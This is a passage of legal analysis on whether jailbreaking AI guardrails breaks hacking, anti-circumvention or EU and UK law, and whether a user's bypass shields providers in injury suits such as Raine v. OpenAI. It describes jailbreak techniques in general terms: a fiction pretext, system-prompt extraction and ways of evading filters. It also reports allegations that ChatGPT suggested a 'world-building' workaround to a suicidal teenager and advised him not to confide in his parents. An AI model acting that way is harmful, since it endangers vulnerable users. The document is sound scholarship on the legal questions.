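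The available metrics also measure different things. FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on most requests in a domain, while OpenAI reports how often its model refuses. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes comparing a system's safety in ordinary use with its safety under attack. The user in case A may want only one answer, so the difficulty of finding a universal jailbreak is a poor guide to how hard it was for her to get that answer.

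A figure for the model alone may not describe the product she used, either. OpenAI says in its system card that its main jailbreak evaluation leaves out the extra safeguards that protect customers' conversations, and it calls the results "directional rather than definitive."

OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers access that ordinary customers do not have, including models with some guardrails removed and the reasoning of its safety monitors. This access probably reduced the hours they needed to find a jailbreak. But someone who copies a published jailbreak may need only a few seconds. A court would have to decide whether to judge a barrier by how hard it was for the first person to defeat or by how hard it was for the defendant.

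Guardrails also change between the offense and the trial. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, and Anthropic says its filters may change in response to experience. A prosecutor would have to reconstruct the barrier as it stood on the day of the offense, perhaps for that particular user. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so two customers could send the same prompt on the same day and face different guardrails.

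Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating combines how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Quartz (2026) reports that the company saw the need for a common approach after the dispute that led to the June 2026 order over Claude Fable 5.

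A jailbreak's severity score could help prosecutors choose serious cases, but it would be a poor test of whether a barrier was strong enough. A jailbreak that is easy to find scores higher, although the ease of finding it suggests a weaker guardrail. The score also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw. It would score zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

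A more workable version of the second rule would require the provider to have used defenses that were normal in the industry. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which is built from defenses that developers already run, could be a starting point. Courts routinely decide whether a company took reasonable precautions, and copyright law's phrase "effectively controls access" raises a related problem. But in a hacking case, the user's guilt would depend on engineering she cannot see. FAR.AI also expects to raise the standard as attacks improve, so a guardrail could lose its legal protection without anyone changing it.

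The first rule gives a user some warning, because she can see a refusal. But a jailbreak that works on the first attempt produces no refusal, and a refusal she sees may be a mistaken response to a harmless request. Under the second rule, she would need to know the guardrail's current strength. By FAR.AI's figures, the same prompt might be lawful on Grok and criminal on Claude. Under the third rule, she only has to know whether she is using her own login and whether the provider has told her to stop using the service.

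That predictability is the best reason to prefer Kerr's rule in a criminal statute. The drawback is that a filter that costs $14,000 to defeat gets no more protection from hacking law than a newspaper's cookie-based paywall. Kerr accepts such results because companies can still use contract law against customers who ignore their limits, and he doubts that many businesses want their customers arrested. But a provider worried about biological weapons has more at stake than a newspaper losing subscriptions, and may find a contract claim a weak substitute.

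### Letting intent do more of the work

Sacharoff argues in *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime* (2020) that courts and scholars should look to the CFAA's mental element, rather than the phrase "without authorization," to limit the statute. In his view, the phrase has an ordinary meaning, roughly "stay out," which judges have obscured by trying to narrow it. A person would be guilty only if she knew that her access was unauthorized. Getting around code could be strong evidence of that knowledge, but it would be neither necessary nor sufficient.

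Sacharoff gives the example of a twelve-year-old who opens a Facebook account without knowing that users must be thirteen. She has broken a rule about who may enter, but he would acquit her because she did not know the rule. The same approach would protect a chatbot customer who rewords a question without realizing that the first refusal was meant to keep her out. It would also protect someone in case C who buys access from a reseller and honestly believes the key is legitimate, and someone in case D who asks a clumsy question and accidentally receives a stranger's records.

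How much this helps a deliberate jailbreaker depends on what she must know to be guilty. Kerr thinks the usual federal rule probably applies, so prosecutors must prove that she knew the relevant facts but not that she understood their legal effect. If a court had already decided that guardrails count as gates, a few refusals would usually be enough to show that knowledge. Sacharoff, drawing on the Supreme Court's decision in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), argues that she must also understand that the rule at issue withdraws her authorization. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that an ordinary customer understood this while lawyers still disagree about jailbreaks.

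Sacharoff wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren*, under which criminal intent cannot make access unauthorized if there was no barrier. Intent can still narrow liability after a court decides which barriers count, and it is most useful under the first rule, which would otherwise reach the most people.

Even then, Sacharoff expects injustice to remain. He would prefer that Congress abolish the simple access offense, which requires no harm beyond the unauthorized access itself. He cites research finding that 47 percent of criminal CFAA cases include this charge.

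### European and British law

Article 3 of European Union Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalize intentional access "without right" to all or part of an information system when it is gained "by infringing a security measure," at least in cases that are not minor. This is a minimum, so national laws may go further. The directive's preamble adds that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability.

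This text excludes the broadest contract theory, but it does not define "security measure" or set a minimum strength for one. A filter fits the phrase more naturally than refusal training does. Even if a guardrail is a security measure, prosecutors in case A must still show that the customer accessed some part of the system without right. They face much the same problem in the United States. Using a stolen key, as in case C, easily fits the text. Case B could be harder to prove than under *Power Ventures*, because a banned user who signs up again through an open registration page may not have infringed any security measure.

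Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 protects a computer even if it has no security measures. Under section 1, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, if he knows that the intended access is unauthorized. Sacharoff proposes a similar test for the CFAA. The maximum sentence under section 1 is two years.

The British definition of access includes running a program, so a prosecutor in case A would not have to show that the computer already stored the forbidden answer. The dispute would be about consent, because section 17 makes access unauthorized if the person lacks consent for access "of the kind in question." In a 1999 extradition case about an American Express employee who looked up accounts outside her assigned work, the House of Lords held that permission to view some data did not extend to other data of the same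 type.

A provider could argue that it consents to ordinary questions but not to jailbreaks. The customer could reply that she used the same program in the same way, by sending it text, and that the provider objected only to the result. Because the Act requires no barrier, a clear contractual ban could matter more in Britain than in the United States, though only against a customer who knew about it. In case B, a message telling the user not to return would show that the provider did not consent and that she knew it, even if she needed only a new email address to get back in.

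The Act also fits case D, including when the attacker plants text for an agent to read. He doesn't have to contact the company's computer himself, because causing any computer to perform a function is enough if he intends to reach records he knows are off limits.

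## Whether copyright's anti-circumvention rule covers AI guardrails

A provider that cannot prove unauthorized access could still try to sue under Section 1201, the federal ban on breaking digital locks. A customer can violate it even on a service she is authorized to use. The provider would have to prove that its guardrail controls access to a copyrighted work and that the jailbreak circumvented that control.

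### The bans on circumvention and on tools

Congress added Section 1201 to copyright law in 1998. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), legislators worried that digital technology let people make near-perfect copies on a vast scale, and they wanted to support the locks copyright owners were using in response.

The basic ban, in § 1201(a)(1), covers the act of circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. To circumvent a measure is to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. On a film disc, the measure is encryption and the information is a key that the film industry licenses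 to makers of disc players. Someone who decrypts the film without a licensed key has circumvented the measure.

The requirement that a measure "effectively" control access is easy to meet. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit said that an access control need not be strong or impossible to circumvent, as long as it provides some degree of control. A provider suing under Section 1201 would therefore not have to show how much time or money it takes to defeat its guardrail.

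Section 1201(a)(2) separately bans trafficking, which means making, selling or providing technology that has circumvention as its main purpose, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for circumvention. Section 1201(b) similarly bans tools that defeat protections for a copyright owner's rights, such as a block on copying.

The trafficking ban could change who is most at risk. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a person who only publishes a jailbreak does not access the provider's computers. But if a guardrail is an access control, publishing the jailbreak might still be trafficking. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. That program was software, however, and a court would have to decide whether a jailbreak written as a paragraph of English counts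 as "technology."

Private lawsuits are easier to bring under the anti-circumvention rule than under the CFAA, because any injured person may sue and there is no $5,000 minimum. Criminal charges are harder to bring, because the violation must be willful and committed for commercial advantage or private financial gain, a requirement that excludes most people in case A.

### Which copyrighted work a guardrail protects

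The provider's software is the most obvious candidate for the copyrighted work that guardrails would protect. The program that runs the model is copyrighted, but the status of the weights is less certain because an automatic process sets them and copyright requires a human author. However, a jailbreaker sees only the model's answer, not the code or the weights. Microsoft's claim about its filters has the same weakness.

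The model's answer, which is what the user wants, is also a poor candidate for the copyrighted work that the guardrail protects. It usually has no human author, apart from whatever the user contributed. Providers' terms also often give customers any rights in the output, and if the user owns the copyright in an answer, she does not need anyone else's authority to read it.

A hidden system prompt fits the law better because people wrote it in advance and a jailbreak can make the model print it word for word. Many system prompts are long enough to qualify for copyright, though copyright protects their wording, not the ideas in the instructions. OpenEvidence's lawsuit included a Section 1201 claim, but no court ruled on it. This argument would not help a provider whose customer extracted instructions for a weapon without revealing the system prompt.

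### Printers, garage doors and a video game

In 2004, two appeals courts stopped manufacturers from using Section 1201 to keep competitors from selling parts and accessories. *Lexmark v. Static Control* concerned printer cartridges that Lexmark sold at a discount to customers who agreed to return them when empty. A chip in each cartridge exchanged a code with the printer, which would not work without the right reply. Static Control sold chips that imitated the code, so other companies could refill the cartridges. Lexmark argued that the exchange controlled access to the program that ran the printer.

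The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because anyone who bought a printer could read that program directly from its memory. The judges compared the code exchange to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. They also noted that running the program only made the printer perform tasks such as moving paper, whereas running a video game produces protected images and sounds.

A model that anyone can download is much like the printer program, because the user already has all of it. The comparison fits a hosted chatbot less well, because the provider keeps the code and weights private, although a jailbreak does not reveal them.

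*Chamberlain v. Skylink* concerned Chamberlain's garage door openers, whose software checked for a different radio signal each time. Skylink sold a universal remote that could open the door without following the sequence. The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink and held that Section 1201 prohibits only access that has a reasonable relationship to the rights copyright protects. Homeowners who had bought an opener were entitled to use its software, so Skylink's remote neither infringed Chamberlain's copyright nor helped anyone else do so.

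That rule would defeat most claims over a jailbreak. A user who gets malicious code from a chatbot may be dangerous, but she has not infringed the provider's copyright. The provider could argue that its case is different because AI providers' terms usually forbid jailbreaking, while Chamberlain had not limited its customers' rights by contract. The court did not decide what would happen if it had.

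The Ninth Circuit rejected the *Chamberlain* rule in *MDY*. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically while its user was away. The game's maker, Blizzard, used software called Warden to scan players' computers for such programs when players connected and while they played. Players who used Glider broke Blizzard's terms, but the court held that they did not infringe Blizzard's copyright. Under *Chamberlain*, MDY would probably have won. The Ninth Circuit instead held that Section 1201(a) gives copyright owners a separate right to prevent circumvention, whether or not it leads to infringement, and found MDY liable for trafficking.

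The judges considered the parts of the game separately to decide what Warden protected. They found that Warden controlled access to the live experience of moving through the game's world, which a player could have only while connected to Blizzard's server. It did not control access to the game's code or to individual images and sounds, because those were on each player's hard drive.

*MDY* is the best precedent for a provider, especially because it binds federal courts in California. A provider could argue that an unrestricted conversation is also a live experience, that its server creates the conversation as the user types, and that the guardrail controls access to it. But the experience in *World of Warcraft* consisted of scenery, characters and sounds that Blizzard's artists had made, and a model's answer usually contains no comparable human expression belonging to the provider. Under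 *MDY*, the provider doesn't have to show infringement, but it must still identify a copyrighted work.

### A sign on the grass and a lock that recognizes faces

Two recent rulings on automated copying of websites help show whether the rule might cover guardrails. In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Sidney Stein (2025) considered a claim by Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, that OpenAI had ignored the robots.txt files on its websites when copying them. A robots.txt file lists the pages that automated programs are asked not to copy.

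Stein dismissed the Section 1201 claim for two reasons. First, a robots.txt file does not control access to a page any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, because a program can load the page without any extra step. Second, even if the file were an access control, ignoring it would not be circumvention, which requires an affirmative act that "disables or voids" the measure, such as decrypting a work or hacking into a computer.

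He distinguished an earlier case, *Healthcare Advocates*, in which a robots.txt file did count as a technological measure. There, the Wayback Machine, an online archive of old web pages, blocked users from archived pages because of the file. That court stressed that it was not making a rule for all such files. The comparison suggests that a written instruction can become part of an access control when software enforces it.

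The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* describes a 2026 ruling that reached the opposite conclusion. Google uses SearchGuard to keep automated programs away from its search results, partly by giving visitors CAPTCHAs. Reddit alleged that SerpApi sold a tool that got past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and that Perplexity used the tool to collect Reddit posts from the search results.

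The court allowed most of Reddit's Section 1201 claims to proceed. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard could not control access to text that anyone could read. The judge answered that SearchGuard sorted visitors, like a facial-recognition lock that admits a home's residents but not other people. The ruling shows how far copyright law can depart from hacking law, since Kerr regards a CAPTCHA as a mere speed bump. The court did not choose between the *Chamberlain* and *MDY* approaches because it thought Reddit's allegations satisfied both. It decided only whether the claims were plausible, so Reddit still has to prove them.

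Refusal training is more of an obstacle than robots.txt, but on balance it is closer to the sign than to the lock. A program that ignores robots.txt gets the page, while a customer who repeats a refused question will often be refused again and has to find better wording. Rewording the question disables nothing, however, because the model's weights stay the same. The statutory definition also requires a step that people take with the copyright owner's authority to gain access. SearchGuard had one, since a person who passed its tests could see the results, but a model trained to refuse everyone has no approved way to get the answer.

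A system prompt that only tells the model to avoid a subject is even closer, although a provider could cite *Healthcare Advocates* and argue that the model enforces the instruction. That argument would be stronger if the model followed instructions as reliably as an archive's software applies a rule.

Filters resemble SearchGuard more than refusal training does. A user gets past a filter by making forbidden content look harmless, much as SerpApi's tool allegedly made a program look like a person. Microsoft also lets approved customers control its filters, so there is an authorized way past them, which refusal training lacks. But most filters control access to answers that nobody has copyright in, whereas SearchGuard protected posts that people had already written.

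The provider has a better case when a filter stops the model from reproducing somebody else's book or article. Ziff Davis alleged that the right prompt can make a model repeat long passages of its training text word for word. That text is plainly a copyrighted work, but it usually belongs to a publisher, and the access control must operate with the copyright owner's authority. A judge in California dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi because Google had not described the terms of its licenses. Reddit succeeded at the same stage because it pointed to an agreement that required Google to protect Reddit's content. An AI provider with a similar license from a publisher might satisfy the authority requirement, but one that had trained on the text without permission would struggle to.

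Even then, a court might decide that the filter protects against copying and does not control access. The judge in Reddit's case drew that distinction when dismissing its claim under § 1201(b). The distinction would matter to an individual user because § 1201(b) bans only trafficking in tools. Someone who got past the filter herself would not violate that section, though she might still infringe the publisher's copyright.

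Whether section 1201 covers case C is also uncertain, though case C is the easiest of the four under hacking law. In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004), a federal judge in New York held that using someone else's valid password does not circumvent a password check. The intruder lacked permission to use the password, but the check worked as intended. Other judges have disagreed, so a provider suing over a stolen access key would be safer relying on the CFAA.

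### The research exemption that the Copyright Office refused

The Copyright Office's 2024 review was the most direct official consideration of jailbreaks under Section 1201. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses of copyrighted works from the ban on circumvention, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office. Applicants must show that the ban is interfering with lawful uses, or is likely to in the next three years. The Librarian granted two exemptions in the first round, in 2000, and the Register recommended more than two dozen in 2024.

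Several existing exemptions cover "jailbreaking," meaning changing the software on a device so that it can run other programs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists them for phones, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers. They do not cover getting a hosted model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse.

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers get around protections on generative AI systems to study problems such as bias. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) calls this "trustworthiness" research. Security testers already had an exemption, but it may not cover bias research, because a model can treat two groups of people differently without having a security flaw.

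Supporters included the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes legal protection for security research. According to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*, supporters argued that the proposal, much like existing exemptions, covered only computer programs and people doing good-faith research. Opponents replied that it was too broad, that it rested on a "sparse, undeveloped record," and that supporters were trying to expand the security exemption too late in the process.

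The law requires the Register to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) supported an exemption modeled on the one for security research. But NTIA doubted that the researchers needed it, because several of the barriers and techniques they had listed did not seem to fall under Section 1201. It asked the Register to say so explicitly if she agreed, because the uncertainty burdened research. If she found that Section 1201 did apply, NTIA thought the researchers had proved the rest of their case.

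NTIA also complained that nobody in these proceedings has much reason to question whether a barrier falls under Section 1201. Supporters of an exemption usually assume that it does, because otherwise they would have nothing to request. Opponents often own copyrights and benefit from a broad reading of the ban. The agency also warned that companies were using access controls for purposes unrelated to copyright, and said the ban was not meant to help device manufacturers control their reputations. An AI provider that objects to a jailbreak because the answer embarrasses it is similarly trying to protect its reputation.

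The Register recommended against the exemption in October 2024. She concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over their own services rather than from Section 1201, so an exemption would not have solved them. Permission to circumvent access controls would not, for example, require a provider to reopen a researcher's closed account. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the Copyright Office found too little evidence that Section 1201 was deterring this kind of research. The Register stressed that a denial was not a judgment on the merits of the activity, and suggested that Congress or other agencies might take up such issues. The Library of Congress (2024) adopted rules based on her recommendations, effective October 28.

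The refusal still gave researchers a useful argument. The finding that the ban was not the source of their difficulties suggests that much of their work was never illegal under Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reads the recommendation as clarifying that neither using jailbreak prompts nor opening new accounts to get back into an AI system violates the section by itself. On that reading, Section 1201 covers neither case A nor case B.

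The argument could protect more people than the exemption would have. The exemption would have covered only good-faith researchers, but whether a prompt circumvents an access control does not depend on why someone wrote it, so a fraudster could use the same argument as a professor. However, the argument gives researchers less certainty. The Register's view does not bind judges, who may find it persuasive but must interpret the statute themselves. An exemption would have given researchers a rule to rely on without having to litigate what a guardrail is.

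### The proceeding that began in 2026

The next three-yearly review is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a full review because of opposition. The security research exemption is therefore likely to continue.

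In a notice on October 28, 2026, the Copyright Office grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, lists several of them, including captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. The list does not include AI research, but it is incomplete. Elsewhere in the notice, the Office says that an existing exemption lets some academic researchers circumvent access controls to compile AI training data. That exemption concerns copying other people's works to build a model, not bypassing a finished model's guardrails.

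Supporters of the ten classes must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

Researchers who ask again for an AI exemption, in this round or a later one, would have to show that they need it by arguing that Section 1201 restricts their work. A provider could later quote that argument against them in court.

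## Whether a user's bypass relieves the provider of liability for the harm

Hacking law and Section 1201 govern what a jailbreaker may owe the provider. But in lawsuits over a death or injury that followed a chatbot conversation, the victim or the family usually sues the provider, and the provider may answer that the user got around its safeguards. OpenAI has raised that defense in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

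### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* contains seven claims. Four allege that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, each under both strict liability, which does not require carelessness, and negligence, which does. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and the injuries Adam could have sued over himself.

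Much of the design claim concerns OpenAI's refusal rules. The parents allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to stay in such conversations. In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, yet ChatGPT never ended a session or started an emergency procedure.

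In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam's own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to his death, as quoted by TechSpot. The Euronews article *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports that OpenAI also faulted Adam for using ChatGPT without parental consent and for bypassing its protective measures. OpenAI also relied on a clause in its terms telling users not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth.

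OpenAI also disputes causation. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

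One exchange in the parents' complaint fits the definition of a jailbreak. When Adam asked about suicide methods, ChatGPT gave him crisis resources. He replied that he was building a character, and ChatGPT then answered the question. But ChatGPT had earlier offered to help if he was asking from "a writing or world-building angle," which the parents say taught him how to get around the safeguard. In many other exchanges they quote, Adam said plainly that he was suicidal, so a bypass could explain only part of what ChatGPT told him.

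The full transcripts may change that account. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the parents quoted the chats selectively and says it gave the court the complete transcripts under seal. The parents later chose to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had ignored the most damaging facts, including the rushed release of GPT-4o, the two changes to its rules on self-harm, and ChatGPT's advice to Adam not to confide in his parents.

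A jury is unlikely to settle these points soon, and nobody has reported a ruling on the bypass defense. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) placed *Raine* and eleven other cases under joint management, over the Raines' opposition, and paused challenges to the complaints until a new judge took charge. The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the two sides still disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product.

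### Design defects and foreseeable misuse

The California Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product.

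The Raines can point to an unusually concrete alternative, because they allege that OpenAI used a stricter refusal rule until May 2024. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that AI may not fit this analysis well, since nobody programs a model's individual answers. This is true of refusal training, but it is a weaker answer to the allegations about monitoring, because ordinary code can end a conversation when a risk score passes a threshold. OpenAI could still argue that cutting off a suicidal person does more harm than continuing the conversation, and the risk-benefit test lets a jury weigh that.

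Strict liability applies only to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service." Judges in social media cases have disagreed about whether platforms are products or services. The National Law Review contrasts a 2023 California ruling that Facebook was more like a service with a federal ruling that examined each disputed feature separately. If the court accepts that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims fail. The negligence claims might survive, although the judge in the Facebook case dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was more like a service. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

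A manufacturer has to design for foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defense only if it was too extraordinary for the manufacturer to have reasonably foreseen and should be considered the sole cause of the harm.

Few jailbreaks would meet that standard. Providers evidently foresee jailbreaking, since they train their models against it, publish the results of jailbreak tests and ban it in their terms. OpenAI's terms for education customers, for example, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations." One of the simplest techniques is to tell a chatbot that a question is for a story, and a provider that offers help with fiction should expect some people to use that pretext.

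A provider would do better to concede that jailbreaks are foreseeable and argue that its design was reasonable anyway. The law does not require a product that nobody can misuse. If a determined attacker spent days defeating well-built filters, a jury could find that the product was not defective. The strength of a guardrail is a poor test of whether a user committed a crime, because the user cannot see it, but a court can fairly weigh it in a tort case against the provider, which built the guardrail and can test it.

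The terms of use offer a provider little protection in a case like *Raine*. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, his heirs may cancel for him. Even when the consumer is an adult, California courts have refused since the 1960s to let a manufacturer disclaim strict liability for physical injuries its product causes. The terms can still serve as evidence that the provider warned users, or that a user knew the provider considered her actions unsafe.

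### Shared fault and superseding causes

If a design was defective and the user was also at fault, comparative fault usually reduces the damages instead of eliminating them. California adopted this rule for negligence in 1975 and extended it to strict product liability three years later. If a jury puts a family's loss at $10 million and assigns 30 percent of the fault to the user, the provider owes at most $7 million. A jury might count a deliberate bypass against an adult who knew the risk.

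A bypass is harder to hold against a suicidal teenager. A jury compares a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, experience and mental capacity. Some courts also refuse to blame a psychiatric patient for self-harm that the hospital had undertaken to prevent. The Raines can make a similar argument, since safeguards against self-harm exist to protect people who may try to hurt themselves. OpenAI would reply that a chatbot company, unlike a hospital, has not taken a patient into its care.

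The provider also avoids liability if its product did not cause the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites California's test for negligence cases, under which the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm, but not necessarily the only one. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not defeat his parents' claim by themselves, but OpenAI can use them to argue that ChatGPT made no real difference.

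A superseding cause is a later event so unforeseeable that the law treats it, rather than the defendant's earlier conduct, as responsible for the harm. Crimes are often superseding causes, but not always. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, an act does not end the defendant's liability, even if it is a crime, when the chance that someone will act that way is one of the dangers that make the defendant careless. For example, if a landlord leaves a lock broken after several burglaries, another burglar's crime does not relieve the landlord of liability, because the risk of burglary is what made it careless to leave the lock broken.

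Providers build many guardrails, such as filters on requests about weapons, because some users would hurt people with the answers. If a filter is carelessly weak and a user gets past it and hurts someone, the provider would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The provider has a better argument when the harm differs from the danger the guardrail addressed, as when someone extracts a system prompt and uses an unrelated recipe in it to poison a rival.

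Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, even when the defendant had behaved badly. California made an exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) for negligence that produces a mental condition in which the person cannot control a suicidal impulse. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged dependence and isolated Adam from his family, which supports a claim that it helped to create his condition and did not merely answer his questions.

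### Victims who never accepted the terms

People who never used the chatbot, such as a shooting victim, have not agreed to its terms of use, bypassed its safeguards or ignored its warnings. The provider therefore cannot use the user's breach of contract against them, or reduce their damages because the user was careless, as it could if the user were suing. California has allowed bystanders to sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), partly because they have no chance to inspect the product or avoid buying it.

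The user's conduct can still reduce what the provider pays, because the jury may assign the user a share of the fault. In California, each defendant is fully responsible for economic losses such as medical bills, but only for its own share of noneconomic losses such as grief. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury assigned 75 percent of the fault for an assault to the attacker, 20 percent to the bar where it happened and 5 percent to the victim. The appeals court allowed this division, so the bar owed only 20 percent of the noneconomic losses.

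Suppose the same percentages apply to a victim who has lost $1 million in income and medical costs and suffered $5 million in other harm. A provider in the bar's position would owe up to $950,000 for the lost income and medical costs and $1 million for the other harm, or up to $1.95 million in all. The attacker would owe most of the rest, but he may be in prison with no money. Florida is less generous to careless defendants. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), its supreme court held that a business that had failed to protect a shopper from a gunman could not shift part of the fault to the gunman.

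Third parties face an obstacle that users often do not, because American law does not generally require a company to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The exceptions include special relationships, such as that between a therapist and a dangerous patient, and cases where the defendant helped to create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a traveling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another driver off the road, and the driver died. The California Supreme Court held the station responsible because its contest had created the risk.

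Plaintiffs in chatbot cases try to fit both exceptions. The families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, say that OpenAI should have told the police about an account it had flagged for gun violence. According to Michigan Public (2026), they also say that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help. The reporting claim depends on a duty to control or warn about another person. The defect claim depends more on what OpenAI built, so it is closer to *Weirum*.

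### If the bypass is also a crime

If courts accepted Kilovaty's argument and treated an ordinary jailbreak as a federal crime, a provider would gain several arguments in tort. It could argue that Congress had placed responsibility on the person who bypassed the guardrail, and that the company was entitled to expect people to obey the law. A jury might also assign a larger share of fault to a user who rephrased a question if the judge calls that user a criminal.

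The provider could also invoke the wrongful-conduct rule, under which courts in some states refuse to compensate people for injuries that result from their own serious crimes. In *Barker v. Kallash* (1984), New York's highest court rejected a claim by a teenager who hurt himself making a pipe bomb, partly from firecrackers that a younger boy had allegedly sold him. A user who jailbroke a model for bomb instructions and injured himself building the bomb would face the same objection. Because building the bomb is a crime, the objection would apply whether or not the jailbreak was also a crime.

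California's version of the rule is narrow. Under Civil Code § 3333.3, a person cannot recover for negligence if his injuries resulted from a felony he has been convicted of. A first offense under § 1030(a)(2) is normally a misdemeanor, and prosecutors cannot convict someone who has died. The section also covers only negligence, so it would not stop a strict liability claim. California has broader doctrines on plaintiffs' misconduct, but under those too, judges consider how closely the misconduct relates to the injury.

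The wrongful-conduct rule does not protect the provider against a claim by a third party, because the victim committed no crime. Making jailbreaking a crime would also do little to strengthen a superseding-cause defense. A person who uses a jailbroken model to plan a murder or a fraud has committed a much graver crime than the jailbreak. If that crime was foreseeable enough to leave the provider liable, an additional computer misdemeanor is unlikely to change the result.

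Lawsuits over stolen data support the view that a user's bypass does not by itself relieve the provider of liability. Breaking into a company's database is a crime, yet customers regularly sue the company for failing to secure it. In 2019 a federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss such claims against Equifax, a credit bureau. The judge rejected its argument that the hackers' crime broke the chain of causation, because such attacks were foreseeable and the company's alleged carelessness was a failure to guard against them. A provider with a weak guardrail is in much the same position, except that the danger may come from its own customers' prompts rather than an outsider's intrusion.

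Courts sometimes treat violating a statute as proof of negligence, but only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The CFAA protects computers and the people who own or keep data on them. It was not written to protect users from dangerous advice, so violating it does little to show whether a user or a provider was more to blame for an injury.

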